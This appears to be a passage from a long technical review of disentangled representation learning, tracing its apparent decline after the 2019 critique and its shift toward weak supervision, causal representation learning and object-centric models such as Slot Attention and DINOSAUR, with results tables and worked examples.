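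Together, the two experiments show that neither weak disentanglement nor an unsuitable task fully explains why the networks failed to generalise across large gaps. Separating the factors was not enough for these networks, but Montero and colleagues allow that it could still be necessary, if a network also needs a mechanism for combining them. They suspect that the networks succeeded on the small gap by interpolating between similar training images, which an entangled model can do as well.

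Even if the decoder fails on perfect input, the encoder might still represent new combinations correctly. *Lost in Latent Space* (Montero, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) tested this with the redrawing task, because it produced much more disentangled codes than unsupervised training. Typical models were almost perfectly disentangled on the training combinations, with alignment scores above 0.95. But they often lost this property on combinations left out of training, where the encoder returned codes that overlapped with those of familiar images. The errors were clearest on dSprites and Shapes3D. On MPI3D the codes shifted less but became more variable.

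The 2022 paper points out that the earlier success with the missing block of positions came from a very simple dataset with two factors. It also describes a study by Schott and colleagues, who tested 17 learning approaches on unseen combinations and values. The models had moderate success on some artificial datasets, including Shapes3D, but did much worse on more realistic images and harder tests. *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024) calls the original hypothesis reasonable but says its early experimental support was not robust.

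Experiments with realistic images of a robot and a coloured cube help to explain why some studies found benefits. In the doctoral thesis *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023), predictors estimated the true factors from VAE codes. Disentanglement did not help when the encoder had never seen the cube's colour, and the VAE reconstructed the cube in a colour from its training images. Yet according to Dapueto, Noceti and Odone's *Transferring disentangled representations* (2024), Dittadi and colleagues had found that disentangled codes can help with generalisation from simulated images to a smaller set of real ones.

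The two results are compatible if the encoder still represents the new images correctly in the second case. Separation then lets a predictor ignore changes in the coordinates it does not use. If the encoder represents an image incorrectly, ignoring a coordinate cannot correct the error. Separation may therefore make the predictor more robust to unfamiliar data without doing the same for the encoder.

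### Real images and blood cells

More recent work on real data often uses some labels and aims for a narrower kind of separation. Dapueto and colleagues trained Ada-GVAE encoders on datasets with known factors, using pairs of images that differed in exactly one factor. They then applied the encoders to other datasets, in some cases after further unsupervised training (fine-tuning) on the new images. To see what survived the transfer, for each factor they trained one classifier on the whole code and another on the single coordinate that best tracked that factor.

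One test applied encoders trained on coloured dSprites to photographs of 51 household objects. A classifier given the whole code identified the object 86.4% of the time, compared with 36.7% for one given only the best single coordinate. For the height of the camera, which had four levels, the figures were 63.7% and 48.6%. Neither classifier could identify the object's rotation better than chance. The high accuracy for objects may have required only colour and rough shape, because the photographs included just one example of each category.

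Fine-tuning often improved the code without improving the separation of the factors. When Dapueto and colleagues moved encoders from coloured dSprites to photographs of 100 objects on a turntable, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 23.3% to 44.2% with the whole code, but only from 13.4% to 13.5% with one coordinate. They conclude that information about the factors usually survives the move to real images, but the separation gets worse. Their main comparisons do not include an ordinary entangled encoder, so the results do not show that starting with a disentangled encoder helped on the new task.

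In biology, separating factors can be useful in its own right. In *Variational Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Slavutsky, Beker and colleagues (2026) analysed gene activity in 13,999 blood cells from eight lupus patients. Of these cells, 6,548 had been exposed to interferon beta, a protein involved in immune responses, and the rest were controls. They aimed to separate the effect of this treatment from differences between cell types.

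Their method, DisCoVR, divides the code into two groups of coordinates. One encoder takes only the cell's data and produces the shared part, z. Another also takes the treatment label and produces the treatment-specific part, w. One decoder reconstructs the cell from z alone, which keeps z informative, and a second uses both parts. A classifier is trained to predict the treatment from the reconstruction based on z, and the first encoder is trained to make that prediction fail.

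On the blood cells, z kept the cell types apart and mixed treated with untreated cells, while w captured the treatment. The other methods either separated the cell types less clearly or left information about the treatment in z. The two decoders also helped connect the code to individual genes. The genes whose activity varied much more in the full reconstruction than in the one from z alone were the ones that responded to the treatment, including ISG15 (interferon-stimulated gene 15).

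This is a real gain in separation, but the experiment did not test whether the codes improve predictions on a later task. DisCoVR also has a much narrower goal than discovering every factor without labels. It separates one known influence from everything else and is not designed to give each remaining factor its own coordinate. The labels it needs were already available because the experimenters knew which cells they had treated.

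## Measuring the decline and weighing its causes

The blood-cell study appeared in 2026 with "disentangled" in its title, so disentanglement research did not end in 2019. Whether it declined depends on whether one counts every paper that uses the word or only those that continue the original programme of separating factors without labels, usually with a VAE. Either count can rise while its share of machine-learning research falls, because machine learning as a whole grew so fast.

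No published yearly count seems to exist for any of these measures. The available evidence consists of lists of conference papers, keyword rankings and researchers' descriptions of the field.

### Papers that use the word

Use of the word "disentanglement" did not collapse after the critique by Locatello and colleagues, which appeared as a preprint in November 2018. In *Disentangling disentanglement: Ideas from NeurIPS 2019*, Vinay Prabhu counted a dozen papers with the word in their titles at that conference, a year after the preprint. But this kind of count includes critical papers as well as those reporting successes. Prabhu sorted the dozen into papers that analysed or criticised existing methods and papers that applied them, and noted that Olivier Bachem, a co-author of the critique, had three papers on the topic there.

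Of the papers ICLR accepted in 2020, 10 have a form of "disentangle" in the title. The 2022 list has at least 8, so the number hardly changed.

Titles are a rough guide, though. The count includes papers outside the programme that started with β-VAE, such as a 2020 paper on how brains and networks group parts of an image and a 2022 paper on separating search from retrieval in attention layers. It also misses relevant work, such as the 2022 paper *Properties from Mechanisms*, which is about identifiable representations but does not use the word in its title.

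Review articles also kept appearing. *Research advances in disentangled representation learning* (Cheng, Meng and colleagues, 2021) and *A review of disentangled representation learning* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) surveyed the field for Chinese journals. In *Disentangled Representation Learning* (2022), a survey later published in TPAMI, Wang, Chen and colleagues wrote that the approach had attracted increasing attention and listed uses in computer vision, language processing, recommender systems and graph analysis.

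Survey writers have some interest in calling their subject lively, and this survey also defines disentanglement broadly. It includes methods that model causal relations between factors, and it treats object-centric learning, which represents a scene as a set of separate objects, as a kind of disentanglement. Under that definition, a researcher who moved from β-VAE to either topic is still working on disentanglement.

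### The share of all papers

In the same ICLR lists, the number of titles fell only from 10 to 8 between 2020 and 2022, but their share of accepted papers roughly halved. The conference accepted 687 papers in 2020, according to Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2020 Venue Overview*, so the 10 titles made up about 1.5%. Paper Copilot reports 1,095 accepted papers for 2022, so the 8 titles made up about 0.7%.

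These counts are too small to support a strong conclusion. If the true share had been the same in both years, we would expect about 7 titles in 2020 and 11 in 2022, and chance would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one about 15% of the time.

As ICLR grows, a topic needs more papers to keep its share of the conference. ICLR accepted 3,703 papers in 2025, according to Paper Copilot. A topic with 10 papers in 2020, or 1.5% of the total, would have needed about 54 in 2025 to keep that share. If it still had 10, its share would have dropped to 0.3%. A blog post, *Top 8 trends from ICLR 2019*, describes a similar effect for generative adversarial networks (GANs). Their share fell from 2018 to 2019 even though the number of papers rose from about 70 to about 100. The post still described GANs as going strong in its heading.

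Keyword data could provide a better count. In *Learning representations of learning representations*, González-Márquez and Kobak (2024) collected 24,445 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2024 and used the authors' keywords to sort about half of them into 45 classes. Disentanglement is not one of the classes. They started from the 200 most common keywords, then removed very general keywords and classes with fewer than 50 papers. The rarest keywords in their table occur 48 times, so disentanglement may have been only slightly too rare to include, especially if researchers worded it in several ways.

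Disentanglement is not among the 50 most common keywords of 2023 submissions ranked in *Visualize ICLR 2023 OpenReview Data*. This shows that it was a small topic by then, but one year's ranking can't show that it had once been bigger.

### The original programme

Work on unsupervised VAE methods continued for years after the theorem. The introduction to *DEFT* (2021) cites the impossibility result and describes methods based on total correlation as still dominant in visual disentanglement. *Disentangling Learning Representations with Density Estimation* (Yeats, ICLR 2023) presented another autoencoder that penalises a measure of dependence between coordinates. The title of *Independence Constrained Disentangled Representation Learning from Epistemological Perspective* (2024) shows that independence was still used as a constraint. The 2026 paper that reported only its best seeds also used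 VAEs.

But this work lost its central place. In a survey favourable to the field, Wang, Chen and colleagues associate VAEs and GANs with its early period and call methods based on them conventional. González-Márquez and Kobak found that both kinds of model went out of fashion at ICLR between 2017 and 2024, while diffusion models became popular. VAEs have many uses besides disentanglement, so their decline doesn't measure the decline of disentanglement research, but it does mean that the original programme's usual tool became less popular.

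The evidence suggests that researchers kept using the word "disentanglement", though probably in a smaller share of papers, and that unsupervised VAE methods went from being the main approach to being one of several. It doesn't show how much the share fell or in which year the fall began.

### What continued

Much of the later work has a narrower aim than finding every factor. In *Can Diffusion Models Disentangle?*, Wang, Mirza and colleagues (2025) study separating content from style. In voice conversion, for example, the content is the meaning of what someone said, and the style includes the speaker's identity, accent and emotion. A system that separates them can reproduce one person's sentence in another person's voice. The researchers credit diffusion-based disentanglement with transforming voice conversion and image editing, but say it is not fully understood whether and how such models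 disentangle.

Their set-up assumes that the learner knows the style of each training example, which they say makes the problem well-posed. The model has to learn a code ẑ for the remaining content. They train it to remove noise from an example x, given the style and the code, and add the penalty

γ · max(0, I(ẑ; x) − ρ),

where I(ẑ; x) is the information that the code carries about the example, ρ is a limit and γ is a weight. The code has no need to repeat the style, which the model already receives, so a tight limit should leave room only for content. AnnealedVAE also set a target for the amount of information in the code, but it had no labels to tell it which information to leave out. Under assumptions about how smoothly the data vary, Wang, Mirza and colleagues prove that the resulting code is almost independent of the style.

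Even then, making the code independent of the style is not enough. Suppose that content and style are independent coin flips, and that the code is 0 when they match and 1 when they differ. The code is independent of the style, and the two together determine the example exactly. But changing the style while keeping the code flips the content too. The paper calls this problem content distortion. It proposes training on extra examples that have the same content in a different style, or restricting the model to data in which content and style occupy perpendicular directions. It also suggests that earlier systems may have avoided the problem because common speech and image datasets happen to favour the right solution, much as Zietlow and colleagues had argued about dSprites.

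Training strategies based on the theory improved results in experiments on image colouring, noise removal and voice conversion for speech classification. This is progress on a useful problem, but one of the problem's two variables is already known. DisCoVR, the method from the blood-cell study, also starts with a known label, the treatment. Purely unsupervised work has continued, including the diffusion autoencoders that Rasal and colleagues tested in 2026, but still on the standard image datasets.

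Theoretical work also continued. Zhang and Sugiyama (2023), in *A Category-theoretical Meta-analysis of Definitions of Disentanglement*, compared the many existing definitions in a single mathematical framework. The number of definitions suggests that the field was active but still hadn't agreed on its goal.

### The theorem and the null results

If the impossibility theorem caused the decline, purely unsupervised work should have fallen soon after November 2018, while work with labels or other supervision should have held up. The evidence partly fits this. Two of the ten ICLR titles from 2020 refer to labels or supervision: *Disentangling Factors of Variations Using Few Labels* and *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*. However, the critics themselves wrote the first, so it is weak evidence that they had persuaded anyone else. The move towards supervision had also begun earlier,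 since Locatello and colleagues cite a 2018 method that learns from groups of related observations.

The longer history fits poorly with the idea that the theorem caused the decline. The core of the theorem had been in print since 1999, yet disentanglement research still boomed from 2016 to 2018. The obstacle's existence was evidently not enough to stop people from working on the problem, and *DEFT* shows that knowing about it was not enough either.

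Publicity may explain why the 2019 paper affected disentanglement research when the 1999 result had not. The 1999 result came from a neighbouring field, whereas the 2019 paper addressed disentanglement researchers directly, named their methods and won a best paper award at ICML. Feng (2021), in *VAE4 Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, a blog post for a university course, recalls that the paper caused "huge controversy" and that some people thought its claims too strong. Feng shared some of these doubts but still thought most of the conclusions valuable for later work on disentanglement. This is only one student's recollection, but it suggests that the critique redirected research as much as it ended it.

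The theorem and the null results on seeds and benefits appeared in the same paper, so the timing of the decline cannot separate their effects. But we would expect researchers to respond to them differently. A researcher convinced only by the theorem would add supervision and continue. One who concluded from the null results that the methods were unreliable and brought no clear benefit would look for stable methods, or for tasks where separation is useful in itself.

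Yeats starts by complaining that disentangled representations "suffer from serious reliability issues" and presents reliability as the new method's main advantage. Voice conversion and the analysis of treated cells need separation for its own sake, so they don't depend on the disputed claim that separation helps with other tasks. But this pattern is weaker evidence of the 2019 experiments' influence than it looks, because people would probably have pursued useful applications even if those experiments had turned out well.

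Locatello and colleagues, who had criticised the field, addressed both problems in their advice. They encouraged work that "deviates from the static, purely unsupervised setting" and asked for evidence of concrete benefits. Much of the later work matches these proposals for reforming the field, but they do not explain why any researchers left.

### The missing benchmark

Several researchers criticised the data. Locatello and colleagues noted that most experiments used toy-like datasets, and in 2025 the organisers of the DRL4Real workshop were still complaining about a lack of realistic benchmarks.

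The lack of a realistic benchmark cannot by itself explain the decline, because the field had none during its boom either. The situation improved slightly in 2019, when MPI3D added a million real photographs, but no revival followed.

The lack of a benchmark could still have made the field vulnerable. Promising results on pictures of hearts and squares can sustain interest in a new field for a few years, but eventually other researchers want results on data they care about. If the lack of a benchmark did hurt the field, disentanglement should have done better in areas with their own tests of success. Voice conversion fits this prediction, since a listener can judge whether the voice changed and the words stayed the same. So does the blood-cell study, where biologists already knew some of the genes that respond to the treatment. But nobody has checked whether disentanglement did better in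 such areas overall.

### The pull of rivals

Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar codes to two altered versions of the same image and different codes to different images. Like disentanglement, it promised useful representations from unlabelled data, but it did not require each coordinate to have a meaning. There was demand for such a method, and *Top 8 trends from ICLR 2019* reports that researchers kept asking how to make unsupervised representation learning work for images.

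If rivals drew people away, disentanglement should have lost share as those rivals grew, and other topics that depended on the same older models should have declined too. The 2019 critique would not explain that wider decline. GANs also went out of fashion, although the theorem has no bearing on their main use as image generators, so something broader than the critique was changing what people worked on.

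The timing differs between rivals. In the ranking in *Visualize ICLR 2023 OpenReview Data*, the keywords moved as follows.

| Keyword | Rank among 2022 submissions | Rank among 2023 submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Representation learning | 4 | 3 |
| Contrastive learning | 10 | 8 |
| Language model | 21 | 16 |
| Unsupervised learning | 32 | 25 |
| Diffusion model | 173 | 14 |
| Large language model | 208 | 32 |

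Contrastive learning was already popular in the 2022 ICLR submissions, which researchers wrote in 2021. At least 17 of the accepted papers have "contrastive" in the title, about twice as many as have a form of "disentangle". Contrastive learning could therefore have contributed to any fall in disentanglement's share between 2020 and 2022. Diffusion models ranked only 173rd at that point, so they came too late to explain much of that fall, though they could explain a later one. Large pretrained models are harder to date because "language model" was a common keyword before "large language model" was.

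Representation learning and unsupervised learning both rose slightly in the ranking over this period, so researchers had not given up on learning from unlabelled data. This fits a shift towards other methods better than a general loss of interest in the goal.

Disentanglement researchers also adopted tools from the rival approaches. Mo, Sun and Li (2023), in *Representation Disentanglement in Generative Models with Contrastive Learning*, added a contrastive objective to an encoder and decoder, and two of the eight ICLR titles from 2022 combine contrastive learning with disentanglement. Diffusion models later replaced the VAE's decoder in some methods. Such papers count as disentanglement research by title but no longer belong to the original programme, which helps to explain why the number of titles held up better than the popularity of VAEs.

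Competition from rival methods best fits the probable fall in disentanglement's share, while the 2019 critique best fits the move towards supervision. The two causes may also have acted together, since researchers are more likely to try a promising new method when the old one has stalled. None of these participants wrote that a single cause made them leave, so this judgement depends on timing and pattern, and the counts are small.

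The dataset that González-Márquez and Kobak released allows a better test, because it contains the year, title, abstract and keywords of every submission they collected. Someone could use it to compare unsupervised disentanglement papers with VAE papers on other topics. If the critique drove researchers away, the number of unsupervised disentanglement papers should have fallen faster than the number of other VAE papers, starting around 2020. The two should have fallen together, mostly from 2023, if diffusion models were the main cause.

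## Where the researchers went and whether the old problems followed

Publication records show where several of the field's leading figures went, but not why they changed topic. In January 2019, two months after Locatello and colleagues released their critique as a preprint, *MONet* (Burgess, Matthey et al., 2019) presented a model that divides a scene into objects. Five of its seven authors had also co-written the β-VAE paper. In 2020, Locatello, Schölkopf and two of their co-authors on the critique co-wrote *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*. Later that year, Locatello helped develop Slot Attention, an object model, during an internship at Google.

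In *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021), Schölkopf, Locatello and others then proposed looking for hidden variables that cause one another. Their co-authors included Bauer, who had also worked on the critique, and Bengio, whose 2012 review had raised many of the early hopes for disentanglement. Maximilian Seitzer, runner-up in the 2019 competition, was a corresponding author of *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* (2022), which applied object models to ordinary photographs.

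### Pairs of images that differ in few factors

By late 2019, researchers were moving to weak supervision, which uses partial information short of full labels. Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* that concerns about purely unsupervised learning had spurred the move. Abhishek Kumar, a co-author, was also an inventor of DIP-VAE.

In *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, the learner sees images in pairs. The second image keeps the first image's values for a random set S of factors and gets new values for the other k factors:

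x₁ = g(z) and x₂ = g(z′), with z′ᵢ = zᵢ for every i in S.

Two nearby frames from a video of a robot arm could form such a pair, because some joints move between the frames and others stay still. Training does not require labels for which factors changed.

Pairs of images that differ in only one factor remove the ambiguity behind the 2019 theorem. A model trained on single images cannot distinguish position and size from their rotated mixtures, ẑ₁ and ẑ₂. But if an object moves and keeps its size, only its position coordinate changes, while ẑ₁ and ẑ₂ both change. A model that must represent every such pair as a change in one coordinate therefore cannot use the mixtures.

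The paper proves that, with unlimited pairs, any model that follows these rules and matches the distribution of the pairs is disentangled, up to the order and scale of its coordinates. The proof assumes that the learner knows k and that g is smooth and invertible. It also assumes that, for each factor, two randomly drawn sets S sometimes share only that factor. This condition fails if, for example, position and size always change together, because no pair would then separate them and the learner could still rotate one into the other.

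The practical method, Ada-GVAE, estimates which factors a pair of images shares. It encodes both images and computes the KL divergence between the two encoder distributions for each coordinate. It sets a threshold halfway between the largest and smallest values. With values of 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 4.1, the threshold is 2.1, so the method treats the first three coordinates as shared. It gives both images the same averaged distribution for those coordinates and otherwise trains like a β-VAE. In most cases β = 1 worked best, so the pairs made β-VAE's extra penalty unnecessary.

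The researchers compared 6,000 weakly supervised models with 9,000 unsupervised ones on five datasets. The weakly supervised models were clearly more disentangled and remained competitive even when the researchers used labels to pick the best unsupervised models.

They also used the reconstruction error after averaging to choose good models without labels, which the earlier methods had failed to do. Averaging does little harm if the coordinates are shared, but it destroys information if each coordinate mixes a factor that changed with one that did not. Models with a low error also tended to support fairer predictions, and their predictions held up better when, for example, all the training objects were red and none of the test objects were.

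The researchers still used the same benchmarks, dSprites, Cars3D, SmallNORB, Shapes3D and MPI3D, and made the pairs by changing known factors. Ada-GVAE did better when fewer factors changed, so its success on real video would depend on how often nearby frames differ in only a few ways. The paper leaves realistic data with unobserved factors to future work.

### Auxiliary variables and interventions

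An extra measurement can also make factors identifiable. Khemakhem and colleagues combined VAEs with nonlinear ICA in work published in 2020. As *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* explains, their approach requires an observed variable u, such as a label, for which

p(z|u) = ∏ᵢ p(zᵢ|u).

In other words, the factors are independent of each other once u is fixed, but their distributions may change with u.

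Suppose u is the time of day. In the morning, position has variance 4 and size has variance 1, and in the afternoon these are reversed. The covariance of the rotated coordinates ẑ₁ and ẑ₂ is half the variance of size minus half the variance of position, so it is −1.5 in the morning and +1.5 in the afternoon. The mixtures are therefore not independent given u, and the learner can reject them. If it ignored the time of day, the two covariances would cancel to zero. The general result needs u to change the factors in enough different ways, so an arbitrary label is not enough.

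Both approaches still treat the factors as independent, at least once u is fixed. Causal representation learning drops this assumption. If rain makes people open umbrellas, rain and umbrellas are correlated in street photographs, and a method that pushes its coordinates towards independence will tend to misrepresent both. Schölkopf and colleagues define causal representation learning as discovering high-level causal variables from low-level observations, and note that most earlier work on causality assumed the variables were given.

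Interventions can replace the assumption that the variables are independent. Suppose the outdoor temperature z₁ influences how high people set a heater z₂. If an experimenter starts setting the heater at random, the distribution of z₂ changes but that of z₁ does not. If a learner used z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂ as its coordinates, both distributions would change. Given that each intervention targets one variable, the learner can reject these coordinates. Locatello describes the image pairs in the same way, with the second image in each pair resulting from an intervention on a random subset of factors.

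This makes the theory's assumptions about the factors more realistic, but it also requires more of the data. *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) points out that most identifiability results assume interventions on every hidden causal variable. Real experiments on cells rarely meet this condition.

### Testing causal methods on a real optical system

Most causal methods have been tried only on synthetic data that their inventors generated to fit the methods' assumptions. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, tested three of them on a physical experiment with known causes.

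The apparatus is a closed tunnel with a coloured light at one end and a camera at the other. Between them are two polarisers, filters that pass light vibrating in one direction, on rotating frames. A computer controls five inputs: the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles θ₁ and θ₂ of the polarisers. The polarisers scale the light that reaches the camera by a factor proportional to

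cos²(θ₁ − θ₂) + β₀,

where β₀ is a small constant for the light that gets through even when the polarisers are at right angles. Reflections from the frames reveal the two angles separately. Sensors along the tunnel also measure the light, and others measure the angles.

The images contain the information the methods need. An ordinary network trained on 5,000 labeled images predicted the five inputs with an average R² of 0.976, where 1 means perfect prediction. Gamella and colleagues also built a noise-free simulator of the tunnel to check whether a method failed because of the real equipment.

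They chose one method from each of three families. Contrastive CRL uses interventions on each input, and it received 10,000 images for each of the five interventions and 10,000 with no intervention. The multiview method compares two different measurements of the same event and tries to recover the inputs that affect both. CITRIS uses a sequence of images and a record of which input the experimenter changed at each step. The table shows the results.

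| Method | Measure of success | Real tunnel | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive CRL | Average correlation with the true inputs (ideal: 1) | 0.285 | 0.891 |
| Multiview | Recovery of the inputs shared by two measurements | Colours but not angles | Similar to the real tunnel |
| CITRIS | Average R² for the matching input (ideal: 1) | 0.092 | 0.120 |

None of the three consistently recovered the inputs. Contrastive CRL did fairly well in simulation, but on the real images it returned a very different causal graph for each of five random seeds. The method assumes that the same inputs always produce the same image, but real lights flicker and real cameras add noise. Gamella and colleagues conclude that the method is highly sensitive to such noise.

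The multiview method had the only clear success. It recovered the three colours from the camera images and the light sensors, even though these sensors violate one of its assumptions. It failed on a problem that looks easier, finding the angle shared by an image and an angle sensor whose reading is almost the angle itself. The part of the network that processed the images failed to capture the angles, although the same network recovered them with an R² of 0.993 when the researchers trained it with labels.

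CITRIS failed on both kinds of data, so noise cannot be the main explanation. Its coordinates also predicted the wrong inputs better than the right ones. On the real data, the highest R² for a mismatched input averaged 0.62, when it should have been near zero.

To give the methods a fair chance, Gamella and colleagues reproduced the original synthetic experiments, searched over many settings and got help from the inventors of two of the methods. They still could not rule out that a different network or more data would have helped the multiview method and CITRIS. They also tested only one method per family, which is a small sample. Because the experimenters decided how the inputs influenced one another, the test mainly checks the assumptions about how causes produce measurements. A later erratum, prompted by discussions with Locatello and colleagues, clarified that different inputs produce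 different images and corrected a statement about R², but the main finding stands.

The test also showed how much the usual evaluation still relied on the true factors. The original CITRIS experiments used them to choose a model during training. Gamella and colleagues considered this step unrealistic and left it out, although their checks suggested that it made little difference. The multiview method received the correct division between shared and unshared coordinates, and contrastive CRL used the true number of arrows to draw its causal graph. Locatello and colleagues had criticised disentanglement research for relying on labels that a real user would not have, and methods meant to replace that research had the same dependence.

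### Scores for variables that cause one another

Dropping the independence assumption also makes success harder to measure. *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which Locatello co-wrote, explains the problem with R². Suppose z₂ = z₁ + e, where z₁ has variance 1 and the independent noise e has variance 0.25. A coordinate that contains only z₁ predicts z₂ with an R² of 1/1.25 = 0.8. This score is high only because the two variables are correlated, so it doesn't show that the coordinate has captured both.

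Correlated causes do not explain the failures in the light tunnel. Correlation mostly inflates scores, by making a coordinate appear to contain more than it does, but the troubling scores there were too low. Gamella and colleagues also scored CITRIS on separate data with independent inputs, so correlation cannot have distorted its results.

Yao and colleagues proposed another score, T-MEX. It tests whether a coordinate still depends on a variable after accounting for all the others, and counts how often the result differs from what the theory predicts. In a simulation, they mixed two unwanted variables into a good code. The R² for the intended variable fell only from 0.998 to 0.939, but the average number of T-MEX errors rose from 0.12 to 2. They also tried the score on models used to estimate, from videos of ants, how exposure to a pathogen affects grooming. Among models that recognised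 grooming at least 80% of the time, those with no T-MEX errors gave better estimates of the effect.

The ant experiment ties the score to a scientific question, which few disentanglement benchmarks did. But T-MEX needs samples of the true variables, so it cannot help someone discover them. The models for the ant videos also learned from labelled examples of grooming.

Other evaluations found similar problems. *CausalVerse* (2025) tested causal methods on detailed simulations that did not always satisfy the methods' assumptions. On three image datasets, a contrastive method had an average R² of 0.97 but an average correlation of only 0.43 between its coordinates and the individual factors. Its representation contained the information without separating it, although the method was designed to recover groups of factors rather than single ones. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) found that every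 identifiability metric it examined fails in at least one common setting.

### How a model divides a scene into objects

Object-centric learning represents each object in a scene separately. Burgess and colleagues argued that the earlier VAE methods ignored objects, so they were limited to simple scenes with one main object. If a picture shows two hearts, a code with a single coordinate for horizontal position can record the position of only one. Their model, MONet, gives each object its own vector, called a slot, and uses the same kind of code in every slot.

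MONet finds objects one at a time. An attention network assigns part of each pixel to the first slot, then part of what remains to the next, and the last slot gets the rest. If the first slot gets 90% of a pixel and the second gets half of the remainder, 5% is left for the later slots. A VAE encodes and reconstructs each region separately, with the same β-weighted penalty as β-VAE.

In one experiment, the researchers supplied the regions themselves to see why this might lead the network to find real objects. The VAE reconstructed scenes better with the true outlines of the objects than when it processed the whole picture at once. Reconstruction was worst with outlines from a different scene. Finding objects therefore lowers the training loss, so training favors finding them. After training on rooms with one to three objects, MONet could also separate the objects in rooms with six.

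The evidence about factors inside each slot was weaker. Burgess and colleagues used the old procedure of varying one coordinate at a time and judging the images by eye, and they showed only some of the coordinates, which they had picked in the same way.

Slot Attention, from Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, lets all the slots compete at the same time. It works as follows:

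1. A convolutional network turns the image into a grid of feature vectors that also record their position.
2. The model draws a starting vector for each slot at random from one shared distribution.
3. It calculates how well every feature vector matches every slot.
4. For each feature vector, it converts the matches into weights that add up to 1 across the slots.
5. Each slot takes a weighted average of the features and uses it to update its vector.
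6. The model repeats steps 3 to 5, usually three times in training.
7. A decoder turns each slot into a partial image and a mask, and combines them into a full picture.

Step 4 makes the slots compete for each feature. If a feature matches one slot with a strength of 2 and another with a strength of 0, the weights are e²/(e² + 1) ≈ 0.88 and 0.12. The weights add up to 1 across the slots, so one slot can gain a larger share of the feature only if another loses some. In ordinary attention, the weights would add up to 1 across the features instead, so several slots could concentrate on the same object.

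Slot Attention receives no object labels and learns only from the reconstruction error. "Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention" evaluates it with the adjusted Rand index, which compares the model's grouping of pixels with the true one, excluding the background. A score of 0 is chance level and 100% is perfect. Slot Attention scored 98.8% on CLEVR6, which has up to six rendered objects per scene, and 91.3% on pictures with several dSprites shapes. IODINE, an earlier method, scored 98.8% and 76.7%. On CLEVR6, Slot Attention trained in about a day on hardware that took IODINE about a week.

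The random seed still affected results on a third dataset, Tetrominoes. One of five runs cut the pictures into stripes, and the researchers left it out of the reported 99.5%. However, that run had a much higher reconstruction error, so a user could have recognised the failure without labels. Locatello and colleagues had found no comparable sign for entangled VAEs.

Slot Attention does not solve the original problem within an object. The model can separate two objects perfectly and still mix all the properties of each, because nothing in its loss requires one coordinate of a slot to hold colour and another to hold shape.

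### Photographs and the challenge from segmentation

*Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* predicted that its method would struggle with complicated backgrounds and textures, and it did. *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* tested Slot Attention on MOVi-C and MOVi-E, rendered scenes of realistic scanned objects, where the method did about as well as dividing each image into regular blocks. On photographs, its groupings did not correspond to meaningful objects, and enlarging the model was not enough to fix this. The proposed explanation is that a network can quickly reduce its error on pixels by learning about colours, without having to find objects.

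DINOSAUR, the method in that paper, changes what the slots have to reconstruct. A network called DINO, which has already learned from ImageNet without labels, turns each image into features h. The slots produce a prediction y, and training minimises

‖y − h‖².

DINO's features tend to be similar across a whole object even when its colours vary, so grouping similar features tends to pick out objects. The paper describes DINOSAUR as the first unsupervised object model to scale to COCO and PASCAL VOC, two standard collections of real photographs.

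Seitzer had also used features from a pretrained network in the 2019 competition, and thought such a network could act as a strong inductive bias for natural images. DINOSAUR relies on the same kind of bias. The 2019 theorem implies that success requires assumptions, and many of DINOSAUR's come from earlier training on a large image collection.

Pretrained features became common, and *QASA* (2026) calls Slot Attention a mainstream approach. But Tian, Yang and colleagues still complained that existing methods group image areas by low-level features such as colour and texture (*ContextFusion and Bootstrap*, 2025). Researchers have also moved on to video. *Semantic Slots for Video Object-Centric Learning* (2026), for example, uses slots that transfer from one image to another.

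In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) argued that other methods had largely solved the problem the field was working on. They compared slot methods with HQES and SAM, two segmentation models that outline the objects in an image. The table gives scores in percent. The foreground score is again the adjusted Rand index, while the overlap score also measures how tightly the outlines fit.

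| Method | MOVi-C: foreground | MOVi-C: overlap | MOVi-E: foreground | MOVi-E: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlotDiffusion | 66.9 | 43.6 | 67.6 | 26.4 |
| DINOSAUR | 67.0 | 34.5 | 71.1 | 24.2 |
| Fine-tuned DINOSAUR | 73.3 | 44.2 | 71.1 | 29.9 |
| HQES | 79.3 | 65.4 | 87.2 | 63.8 |
| SAM | 79.7 | 73.5 | 84.7 | 69.7 |

The segmentation models scored higher than the slot methods on every measure, without any training on these datasets. But they had learned from outlines in other images, while slot methods try to find objects without outlines. The comparison therefore doesn't settle whether a model can learn to identify objects without supervision. It does give people who only need to find the objects in a picture a strong reason to use a segmentation model.

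Rubinstein and colleagues then cut out each object, encoded it separately and used the encodings to classify images with misleading backgrounds. On one difficult set, outlines from HQES gave 78.5% accuracy, and those from fine-tuned DINOSAUR gave 71.5%. Some results on easier sets were close to 100%. But the method must select the relevant object before classifying the image, and one of the two selection rules they studied uses the correct label to do this. They describe that rule as a way to test the representation, not as a practical method.

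Their broader criticism was that researchers mostly measured how well slots outlined objects and had little evidence for the promised gains in generalisation and learning from fewer examples. Disentanglement scores had likewise provided little evidence of the benefits researchers promised.

The best reply so far is new evidence on those benefits. *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Seitzer and Bauer, tested whether slots help a network answer questions about unfamiliar combinations of familiar properties. The easy version excluded 20% of the possible objects from training. The medium version kept roughly half of the remaining objects, and the hard version kept roughly half of those.

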